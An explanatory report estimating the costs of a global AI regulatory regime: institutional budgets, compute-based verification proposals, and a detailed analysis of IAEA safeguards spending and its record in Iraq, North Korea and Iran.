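# What a global AI regulatory regime would cost: monitoring, inspectors, enforcement and institutions

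## What a global AI regime would have to pay for

A global AI regulatory regime would consist of rules on advanced artificial intelligence that many states accept, and organisations that write those rules, check whether states and companies follow them, and respond when they do not. No such regime exists as of December 2026, and no international body inspects AI development. People who propose one often cite as a model the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Wasil (2024) recounts in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is one of them.

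Nobody has ever run an AI inspectorate, so estimates of what one would cost have to come from comparison and calculation. People who agree on the facts can still reach very different estimates, depending on whether they have in mind a panel of scientists or inspectors at data centres, and whether they count the organisation's payroll or what companies lose.

### The jobs such a body could do

Scientific assessment is probably the cheapest part. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change summarises research that other people have done and paid for. Its authors volunteer their time, so the panel pays mainly for a secretariat, meetings and travel.

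Setting standards also takes expert time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and the American standards institute NIST have been working out how to test advanced AI models. Committee members' employers typically carry much of the expense of such work, so a standards body's own budget is a poor guide to what its standards cost to write.

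Verification, in which one party checks that another is keeping to agreed rules, requires people in the field. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can send inspectors to any member state and launch a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator within 12 hours of giving notice. A body that promises to inspect that quickly has to pay for staff and equipment even when no one requests an inspection. Its routine costs also grow with the number of sites it covers, unlike those of a scientific panel.

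Most of the cost of enforcement falls outside the inspecting agency's budget. When the IAEA found Iran in breach of its obligations, it could only report the matter to the United Nations Security Council. The penalty was economic sanctions, which reduce trade and take diplomatic effort, and neither appears in the agency's accounts. Paying for inspectors also doesn't guarantee that violators will be penalized. In Wasil's other case, the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia then blocked anything stricter in the Security Council.

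The cost of sharing AI's benefits would depend on how much donors chose to give. The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology alongside its inspections, and Belfield wants an international AI agency to likewise widen access to AI while monitoring compliance. Training courses would require modest sums, but giving poorer countries large numbers of advanced chips could cost more than all the inspectors.

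### Why most proposals watch the chips

Developers train an AI model by running it over huge amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers. The model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). "Compute" more generally means the computing power used to train or run AI systems. According to Belfield's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers use AI chips, specialised processors that perform many operations at once. They install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings that supply the electricity, cooling and network connections.

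A training threshold is a set number of computing operations used to train a model. A developer whose model exceeds it takes on extra duties, such as notifying a government or sharing safety test results. In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the American executive order that used the higher figure. A company can work out a model's training compute in advance. Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, but governments often learn this only after the developer has trained or even released the model. A threshold also keeps the number of regulated companies small by exempting those below it.

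Models also depend on data and algorithms, but anyone who has those can copy them. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that compute is the easiest of the three inputs to place under controls that another state could check, because chips are physical objects. Few companies make them. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that export nuclear technology. He expects that international rules could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies.

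Any cost estimate depends heavily on whether the most capable systems will go on needing the largest data centres. Belfield assumes they will, but they may not. On the trend he cites, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be possible by 2030, using tens of millions of chips and drawing 5 gigawatts, which would be hard to hide. But he concedes that his proposals would be much less useful if developers learned to train models across scattered sites, or found algorithms that needed much less compute. Harack and colleagues deliberately start from those pessimistic assumptions. If scattered training works with little loss of efficiency, a regime has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. A budget figure therefore means little until its author says whether it would pay for inspecting the main sites of ten companies or every building with a few racks of chips.

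### What checking would involve

A state can estimate roughly how much computing capacity another state has, without its permission, by studying satellite images of its power lines and data centres. But the images don't show what the chips are computing. Checking compliance with rules on computation therefore requires the cooperation of the inspected state, which has to prove its compliance without revealing its secrets.

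Belfield sketches how that cooperation might develop, starting within individual countries. Companies first notify their government before large training runs and report their large data centres. Later, auditors receive anonymised reports on how heavily chips are being used. In one version, the auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is working on. Eventually, inspectors visit the data centres to confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips and that the contents match the reports. An international agency could then monitor these national systems, and might one day run inspections itself.

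Harack and colleagues describe a more demanding scheme for use between rivals. It requires narrow-purpose verification hardware inside data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have checked and can use to run sensitive computations without revealing them. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. States could already pool resources for a joint AI project with adequate assurance that nobody was misusing them. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to check even after those five years.

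### Four kinds of cost

The institution's own budget covers salaries, travel, equipment and a headquarters. Member states usually fund it through mandatory or voluntary contributions. This is the easiest cost to find because international bodies publish their budgets, and it is what people normally mean when they ask what an "IAEA for AI" would cost.

Companies and governments also spend money on being inspected. They have to prepare declarations, escort inspectors, answer questions and protect trade secrets during visits. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what developers spend, because a threshold would cover only a few companies, each making perhaps one or two training runs above it a year. That seems plausible for notifications and paperwork. But he also expects training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, and one per cent of a $10 billion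 run is $100 million, which is comparable to an international organisation's budget.

The costs also include research that has to succeed before the monitoring can work, such as developing the verification hardware that Harack and colleagues have in mind. This spending comes early, possibly before any treaty exists to fund it, and whoever pays takes the risk that the technology fails or that the states never agree.

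The last kind of cost is forgone output, meaning the products, services and discoveries that never appear because the rules delayed or prohibited the work behind them. Its size depends far more on the rule than on the number of inspectors. A duty to notify a government before training costs the economy almost nothing. At the other extreme, Wasil discusses an "island" proposal from Ian Hogarth, chair of Britain's AI safety institute. A single secure international laboratory would do all research on superintelligence, and everyone else would have to stop. The laboratory and its inspectors might cost far less than the output lost to the prohibition. Estimating that loss means guessing what companies would otherwise have built, and a fair account would also subtract the harm that the rules prevented.

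Costs can move between these headings without reducing the total. A government can keep its inspectorate small by making companies hire auditors. A monitoring device fitted to a chip requires research spending, then imposes costs on the chip's owner, including forgone output if it slows the chip down. An estimate that covers only the institution's budget will miss these costs.

### The industry's spending as a yardstick

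The companies that a regime would watch are spending far more than most public budgets. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the plans that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had announced by the end of October 2026 and found a total of $720–740 billion in capital spending for the year. The total in January was a little over $640 billion. The October figure includes $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The four had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. A thousandth of the full-year plan would be roughly $730 million.

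The total covers all capital spending, including some unrelated to AI, though most of the third-quarter money went on chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. It leaves out other companies, including all Chinese ones and SpaceX, which alone planned $88.1 billion of investment for 2026, according to the same article. The total also measures the size of the build-out rather than spare cash. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had a negative free cash flow of $45.2 billion.

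### What exists in December 2026

Nothing in place today comes close to an inspectorate. The European Union has its AI Act, China and some American states have their own laws, and several leading companies have signed voluntary accords with governments. Some countries run AI security institutes, public bodies with their own staff and budgets that test advanced models. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI that assesses evidence but has no power to inspect.

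China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first exchange on AI within their trade talks (秦, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). The White House then said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as the Trump administration calls it, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two sides set the session for 27 November, according to a Taiwanese news report (聯合新聞網, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but there is no public confirmation that it took place. Its aims were modest, with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaking of exchanging best practices for testing models before release and of a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

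Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. So there is not yet a monitoring plan to price. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think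 tank, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even the incident channel would first require each government to have a domestic system that obliges large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Each would probably also need technical staff for this work, in an existing AI safety institution or a new regulator.

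## Estimates drawn from the budgets of existing international bodies

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) estimates what such a body would cost from the annual budgets of 20 existing international organisations. Curl, then a law student at Harvard, sorted the organisations into six groups by function and gave a cost range for an AI body that did each job. The costs vary enormously. By his figures, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) costs $10 million a year, while states spend $3 billion a year on the International Space Station.

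| Function | Curl's annual range | Existing example | How an AI body would differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | $5–50 million | IPCC | It would have to report more often and probably pay its experts |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million | Network of national AI safety institutes | States may refuse to give up decisions on a strategic technology |
| Standards enforcement | $50–500 million | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | It would have many more developers to check |
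| Systemic risk and crisis response | $100 million–1 billion | World Health Organization | Many crises would need specialists from other agencies |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Matching industry's computing power may be impossible; studying only AI's risks would cost less |
| Benefit sharing | $1–10 billion | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries | Access to software can be cheap, but internet infrastructure is not |

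A proposed agency may span more than one row. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* describes an agency that would track chips, inspect data centres and audit the AI systems inside them. Belfield wants his version of an "IAEA for AI" to spread access to AI as well. Adding the benefit-sharing row to the enforcement row multiplies both ends of the estimate by 21, so cost estimates for two agencies with the same name can differ by more than a billion dollars a year.

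### Why each range spans a factor of ten

The top of every range is exactly ten times the bottom, so the ranges are order-of-magnitude estimates rather than margins of error around a best guess.

The estimates vary widely partly because they depend on how much work governments want done. Curl notes that Britain's AI safety institute had a budget of £100 million (about $132 million), while its American counterpart had $10 million. Both belonged to the same network, but the British institute did everything from setting standards to awarding research grants, while the American one concentrated on testing models.

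Estimates drawn from a single organisation's budget can differ nearly as widely. The World Organisation for Animal Health adopted a budget of €21.9 million for 2026 (WOAH, 2025). Only €2.9 million of this is for setting standards and putting them into practice, while €11.2 million is for governance and general administration. An estimate for a standards body could reasonably use either the standards line or the total, which is seven and a half times as large, since writing standards also requires an office and meetings.

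Two of Curl's examples of joint research fall below his floor of $1 billion a year, even though his range spans a factor of ten. The United States' National AI Research Resource, a plan to give academics computing power, had an estimated budget of $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, spends $30 million a year on computing. Neither is an international body, but both show that useful research can be cheap when nobody is trying to match the largest companies.

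### What an existing budget can't show

Curl calls existing budgets "imperfect proxies" for an AI body's costs. They could overstate or understate those costs, so the actual figure could fall above or below his ranges.

A budget shows what members agreed to pay, which can fall well short of what the work requires. In the IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025*, its head kept to "zero real growth", meaning that spending could rise only with inflation, while noting that members' demands were increasing. In the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the European Union then backed the draft budget for 2027 "in the spirit of consensus" but warned that the budget's real-terms cuts could not last without harming the agency's programmes. An AI estimate based on the IAEA's budget could therefore be too low. However, the IAEA also promotes nuclear power and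 medicine, so its full budget overstates what inspection alone costs.

Budgets also differ in how much of the members' own contributions they include. The IPCC's $10 million leaves out its authors' unpaid time, while the space station's $3 billion counts what the member states spend. Comparing the two figures directly therefore exaggerates the difference between a scientific panel and a joint project, although the real difference is surely still large.

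For AI inspections, the costs missing from an agency's budget could be considerable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the cost of each proposed check separately and describes giving international inspectors access to code as "extremely costly" in general. Temporary access with good precautions would be somewhat better. Much of this burden would fall on developers rather than the agency.

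An IAEA-style budget is a more reasonable guide for an agency that counts chips than for one that tests models. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and look for traces of fissile material without being as capable as the people they inspect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector checking what an AI system can do has to be about as capable as the developer. If so, an AI inspectorate would need expensive specialists, and perhaps powerful AI systems of its own. The nuclear comparison works better for hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a chip registry to the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material, and the monitoring of electricity use to its environmental sampling, though it warns that every such analogy has significant limits.

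Proposals also differ widely in how many sites they would cover. Curl suggests that an enforcement body could concentrate on the most capable models, which about 40 companies were developing when he wrote. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. It would require every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach many universities and medium-sized firms. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips.

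That number could also grow quickly. According to an estimate cited in the draft treaty, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. Inspectors would have to lower the size threshold at the same rate to keep catching the same capabilities, and a threshold of 16 chips would fall below a single chip within three years. The treaty would therefore restrict research on better algorithms. Enforcing that restriction would mean verifying the activities of thousands or tens of thousands of researchers through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower programmes, and a nuclear inspectorate's budget is little help in estimating what that would cost.

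### Other price tags

Cost estimates are easier to find for AI aid funds and laboratories than for inspectorates. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial commitment of $1–3 billion to help a group of the least prepared countries over two to four years, or $250 million to $1.5 billion a year. Most of that annual range is below or near the bottom of Curl's range for benefit sharing.

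The fund can be this cheap because it aims to provide only the minimum: basic computing power, data and skills, existing models that local developers can adapt, and a national strategy. It would not help poor countries train the most advanced models. It relies entirely on voluntary contributions. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set a target of $3 billion, less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News (2026).

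The sums announced for other funds vary widely. Belfield reports that a French government commission recommended a €500 million international fund for public-interest AI. A 2025 summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund for the continent. The United Nations cautions that several such funds were announced without a clearly identified source of money, so these figures may reflect ambition more than cost.

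The largest sum with a defined purpose comes from a European think tank, the International Center for Future Generations. Its *CERN for AI* proposes €30–35 billion over three years, or €10–12 billion a year, for a laboratory working on trustworthy AI. That is around or above the top of Curl's joint-research range because it assumes the laboratory needs computing power competitive with industry's. Under the center's later *Building CERN for AI*, the EU and participating countries would provide most of the money. Even €10–12 billion a year may be too little for the stated aim, since Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned more than fifty times as much capital spending for 2026.

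Proposals for a regulatory agency tend to give less detail on which to base an estimate. Robinson's proposed International AI Agency could start with about 70 staff, according to RCN America DC (2025). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes it as a body convened by the United Nations and running in an initial form by 2028. The agency would have to spend more than $700,000 a year per employee to reach even the $50 million floor of Curl's enforcement range, so it would either begin well below that range or spend heavily on things other than staff. Robinson uses the IAEA's modest beginnings as a model. The IAEA now has about 2,500 staff and 180 member states, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, so a founding budget would be a poor guide to the eventual one.

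In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative. The agreement lists sources of income, including members' annual contributions, donations and revenue from projects, but leaves the organisation's council to set what each member pays (Magliveras, 2026). It takes effect once three states have ratified it, so the organisation could start with three contributors or with dozens. Its functions are cooperation, capacity building and the alignment of standards, so its spending will be of little use for estimating the cost of inspections.

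International officials have used a more transparent method for bodies unrelated to AI. The secretariat of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, estimated that a planned centre to advise states on investment disputes would cost $422,528 to set up and about $4.87 million a year to run. It started from an expert study and stated assumptions, and also considered the budgets and fees of two comparable bodies. The set-up figure is far too precise, but anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and recalculate the total.

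A range taken from other organisations' total budgets does not show what each task would cost. A more detailed estimate for AI would begin with a list of tasks. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) partly provides such a list by assessing 24 of the IAEA's verification tools separately for possible use on AI. A cost estimate would still need the number of sites, how often inspectors visit them, and how many staff each visit takes.

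### Whether money is the obstacle

Curl doubts that funding is the obstacle to an enforcement agency. Production of advanced AI hardware is concentrated in a few countries, notably the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Their governments can already set standards and impose export controls with a handful of allies, so he questions why they would defer to a multilateral agency, even one with a larger budget. He also doubts that more money would help a scientific panel if the real difficulty is that nobody can predict AI progress well.

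The figures support him. The top of his enforcement range, $500 million a year, is less than a thousandth of what the four technology companies planned to invest in 2026, and rich governments could find the money if they wanted to. But their treatment of the IAEA suggests that funding and political will are hard to separate. States that could easily afford to give the agency more have held its budget down, and the first effect of weak political support for a body would probably be a shortage of money.

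The strongest reply to Curl is that money can help create political will. Harack and colleagues argue that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. A government might accept limits if its rival did too, but refuse to sign if it can't check that the rival is complying. Curl lists fear of leaking sensitive information among the barriers that people overlook when they call for more resources, but verification hardware is supposed to reduce that fear, and developing it takes money.

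The historical record partly supports this reply. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), which looks for lessons for coordinating solar geoengineering, finds that shared measurement has been essential to cooperation on contested technologies. The nuclear test ban treaty's worldwide sensor network sends its data to every signatory, which has made coordination easier. But good measurement did not overcome the political barriers to a binding ban, and in other arms control agreements, political will eroded faster than monitoring could compensate. Spending on verification therefore seems to be necessary for some agreements, but it does not guarantee them.

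Belfield instead proposes making membership valuable. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, participating countries would not export large quantities of advanced chips to any state that had failed to comply with the agency's rules. Because chips go out of date within a few years, a state could not avoid the restriction by stockpiling them. The restriction gives importing countries a strong reason to join. It does less to persuade the chip-producing countries that Curl is worried about, although Belfield expects them to want protection from "compute havens" that would undercut their own regulations. He also thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency would be easier to agree on, but it would not inspect China, the most important rival.

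The draft superintelligence treaty acknowledges that the political will for its full programme did not exist in 2025. It proposes starting with cheaper confidence-building and transparency measures and adding the inspections later. Governments would therefore have to pay for the early work before they knew whether an inspectorate would ever be created.

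## Nuclear inspection: what the IAEA spends and what it has caught

The IAEA's accounts separate the cost of inspection from the cost of its work on nuclear power and medicine. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million pays for nuclear verification, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The Agency hopes donors will give €51 million for verification work and equipment that the regular budget doesn't cover.

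### How safeguards work

The IAEA calls its checks on nuclear material "safeguards". Most of them follow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars every other member from acquiring nuclear weapons. Each of those other members must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material.

The state first sends the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and the design of every facility that handles it. Inspectors then visit to check that each facility matches its design. A rule called modified Code 3.1 requires the state to submit the design as soon as it decides to build. The older rule let states wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, which left inspectors little time to plan where their instruments would go.

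After that, much of the work is bookkeeping. The plant's operator records all material entering and leaving, and a national authority passes the records to the IAEA. Periodically the operator measures everything on the site, and inspectors check the result against the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The gap between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is rarely zero, because instruments are inexact and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors look for a gap larger than measurement error can explain. They judge its size against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

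This works well at a power reactor, where the fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count, but less well at a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium. If such a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error could be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Extra bookkeeping can't eliminate this error, so inspectors also have to watch the process.

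IAEA inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. They fix a tamper-evident seal to a container, and if it is intact at the next visit, they usually don't need to measure the contents again. An American Nuclear Society fact sheet lists 24,800 seals, 1,563 surveillance cameras and 137 remotely monitored facilities for 2018.

How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, as it reminded Iran in a July letter (IAEA, 2025). During a visit, inspectors count items, take readings with radiation detectors and send small samples of material to a laboratory.

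Inspectors also take environmental samples, typically by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A laboratory then searches the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. A few particles of highly enriched uranium in a building that supposedly never held any can reveal work the state did not declare. In 2018 the IAEA took 481 environmental samples and about as many samples of nuclear material.

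All this still depends mainly on the state declaring its sites. A state can choose to add an Additional Protocol to its safeguards agreement, which requires it to report on related activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to more places, within 24 hours and sometimes with as little as two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Inspectors used this access 183 times in 2018, up from 140 in 2017.

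### What a visit costs

The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations in 2025, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad (2026), which cited the Agency's annual safeguards statement. The verification budget was €171.4 million that year too, or an average of about €57,000 per verification. Agency head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field, according to Shorouk News (2026), another Egyptian outlet, so the same budget comes to roughly €12,000 per day.

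Most of this money doesn't go on visits, as the Agency's plans for 2026 show.

| Use of the money | Regular budget, € million | Sought from donors, € million |
|---|---|---|
| Three divisions that carry out inspections | 68.6 | 1.4 |
| Instruments, including seals and cameras | 25.0 | 8.7 |
| Computer systems and security | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 | 1.6 |
| Analysis of declarations, satellite images and other information | 14.4 | 5.2 |
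| Laboratory analysis | 12.6 | 3.4 |
| Methods, planning and training | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Monitoring Iran's 2015 deal; readiness for North Korea | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Special projects | 1.9 | 0 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 171.4 | 40.2 |

The inspection divisions receive 40 per cent of the verification budget, or about €23,000 per verification. Anyone who used this lower figure to estimate the cost of AI verification would be assuming that somebody else had already paid for the laboratories, the instruments and a secure computer network.

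The €57,000 average leaves out most of the Agency's central administration, which costs €94.6 million a year. Verification accounts for half of the Agency's other spending, so assigning it half of the administrative cost raises the average to about €73,000. If donors also paid for all the extra operating work in the table, the average would reach €86,000. Another €11.1 million of equipment and other capital spending on verification also lacks secure funding.

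The IAEA pays its former staff's health insurance as the bills arrive and has saved nothing towards future bills, so its annual totals leave out a liability that stood at €409 million at the end of 2023. A new inspectorate would look cheap by comparison for its first few decades because it would have hardly any retirees.

Visits also differ greatly. Verifications in 2018 averaged 4.5 field days each, but that average combines short-notice visits with long stays at complicated plants. Countries differ even more. The 2026 budget for ordinary safeguards in Iran, one of 190 states, is €10.5 million, or 15 per cent of what the inspection divisions receive.

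Inspections in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, by contrast, get about €1.5 million from the regular budget, and the Agency is asking donors for nearly as much again. These states accept safeguards voluntarily, at selected facilities, and can withdraw material from safeguards. The IAEA therefore spends most of its inspection money on other countries, but an AI inspectorate would probably have most of its work in two of the five, the United States and China.

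### How many inspectors there are

Press reports have put the number of IAEA inspectors at 800. Judging by the budget, this figure seems to cover most of the safeguards department, including analysts, technicians and managers.

Salaries and benefits cost €324.1 million, or 74 per cent of the Agency's operating budget. That is around €130,000 for each of its roughly 2,500 employees. If the three inspection divisions also spend 74 per cent of their money on staff, they can employ about 390 people. On the same assumption, the whole verification programme can employ about 980.

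Both numbers are probably too high, because donors pay some of the 2,500 employees, so the true cost per employee is above €130,000. The 390 would also include managers and assistants. But even if the inspection divisions spent their whole budget on salaries, they could afford only about 530 people, so 800 inspectors is implausible unless many of them work elsewhere in the Agency.

If the estimate of 390 is right, each person would spend an average of 36 days a year in the field. The rest of the job is preparing visits, writing them up and assessing whether everything the Agency knows about a state is consistent. A budget based only on days at inspected sites would therefore fund far too few people.

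### More material, the same money

The amount of nuclear material under IAEA safeguards has risen 17 per cent since 2018, from 212,814 significant quantities to about 250,000. The number of facilities and other locations has risen from 1,314 to more than 1,400. Field verifications have stayed at about 3,000 a year, and days in the field have risen by only a few per cent. The verification budget is the same in cash terms for 2025, 2026 and 2027, so inflation is reducing what it can buy.

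Inspections may still be as thorough as before. Much of the added material is probably plutonium inside used reactor fuel, which is bulky, highly radioactive and slow to turn into a weapon. Cameras and remote monitoring can also replace some visits. But the IAEA has less spare capacity to respond if several countries need more attention at once. "Our workload will only keep growing," Massimo Aparo, its head of safeguards, said when the IAEA published its 2024 results.

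The IAEA has to spend money on new kinds of facility before they open. It has budgeted €789,000 for 2026 to develop safeguards for one fuel plant in Japan. Finland and Sweden are preparing to bury used fuel deep underground, where inspectors could not easily measure it again, so the inspectors' checks before burial must be reliable enough not to need repeating.

Technology can also create permanent costs. The IAEA finished modernising its safeguards computer systems in May 2018, on schedule and within budget, according to its *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019). Eight years later, it needs €18.2 million a year for computing and security and is seeking another €7.8 million from donors.

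The Agency has nevertheless kept up its annual assessments. For 2025 it reached conclusions about 179 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, all with Additional Protocols. This is its strongest conclusion, and it requires finding neither diversion of declared material nor signs of undeclared material or activities. Another 63 states with protocols received a weaker conclusion that covered only declared material, because the Agency was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities. It also gave the weaker conclusion to 32 states without protocols.

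Two years earlier, the IAEA had drawn conclusions for all 189 states then under safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The number fell because the IAEA stopped drawing conclusions for eleven states that hold an old version of an agreement called a small quantities protocol, not because it caught more states cheating. These states have little or no nuclear material, and the old version suspends most checks. The IAEA's board approved a stricter version in 2005. After waiting two decades for the remaining states to adopt it, the Agency is "no longer able to draw a safeguards conclusion" for them, according to an IAEA report (2025). Four states switched in 2025. The others can switch by exchanging letters with the Agency, which costs almost nothing.

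### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the non-proliferation treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha during the 1980s. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found it in order, but Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings, so more frequent inspections of the same kind would still have covered only the declared fuel.

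Inspectors discovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council gave them far wider powers there. They also learned that Iraq had started a rushed plan to make a bomb from the declared fuel, taking advantage of the gap of about six months between inspections, but bombing interrupted the work. More frequent inspections could have helped against this plan, though they would have cost money. Iraq exposed a weakness in the Agency's legal powers and, to a lesser extent, in how often it inspected.

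The IAEA responded by introducing environmental sampling and making more use of satellite images and other outside information. In 1997 its board approved the model for the Additional Protocol. These reforms gave the Agency new powers but also added to its costs. It now spends €27 million a year on laboratories and information analysis, although it would have done some of that work without the reforms.

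### North Korea: caught, then lost

The IAEA began inspections under North Korea's safeguards agreement in 1992, and laboratory tests soon showed that the country had separated plutonium on more occasions than it admitted. In 1993, the Agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and the Agency reported the country to the UN Security Council.

A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's known plutonium programme while inspectors watched. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003. It tested its first nuclear device in 2006. Inspectors later returned, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009.

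The IAEA still follows North Korea's programme from outside, using satellite images that can show construction but can't measure the uranium inside a building. Grossi told the agency's board in November 2026 that North Korea had been expanding its enrichment site at Yongbyon since mid-September and had finished the exterior of the extension by the end of October, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*.

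Keeping inspectors ready to return costs the IAEA little. It has set aside €0.9 million for this in 2026 and wants another €0.3 million from donors. The money pays for reports, training and plans for different ways inspectors might return. A larger budget would not give them access.

### Iran

Iran's record is the most useful of the three for judging costs, because the IAEA has worked there with wide access, limited access and almost none.

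Iran kept its enrichment programme secret for years until opponents in exile exposed a large plant in 2002. The next year, IAEA inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at an electrical workshop, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026). Iran said the particles had arrived on imported equipment, and the IAEA later found that most of the evidence supported this explanation. Environmental sampling had helped to uncover Iran's centrifuge work, but it did not prove that Iran had made the highly enriched uranium itself.

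The IAEA has since concluded that three other locations were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work there used undeclared nuclear material. Safeguards uncovered this work well over a decade late. Iran had cleaned up some of the locations by the time inspectors asked about them, and the IAEA cannot establish where all the material went or whether it is still outside safeguards.

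In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors gained much wider access, including under the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA began monitoring the limits in January 2016. The United States left the deal in 2018. According to the IAEA (2025), Iran stopped applying the deal and the protocol on 23 February 2021, and it also stopped following modified Code 3.1.

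The Agency's plans for 2026 still included a budget line for the Iran deal. The regular budget provides €2.3 million and the Agency hopes for €4.6 million from donors, about €7 million in total. Ordinary safeguards in Iran take another €10.5 million. The combined €17.4 million is about a tenth of the verification budget, so close monitoring of one troublesome country was affordable, although the Agency relied on donors for two-thirds of the money for the deal itself.

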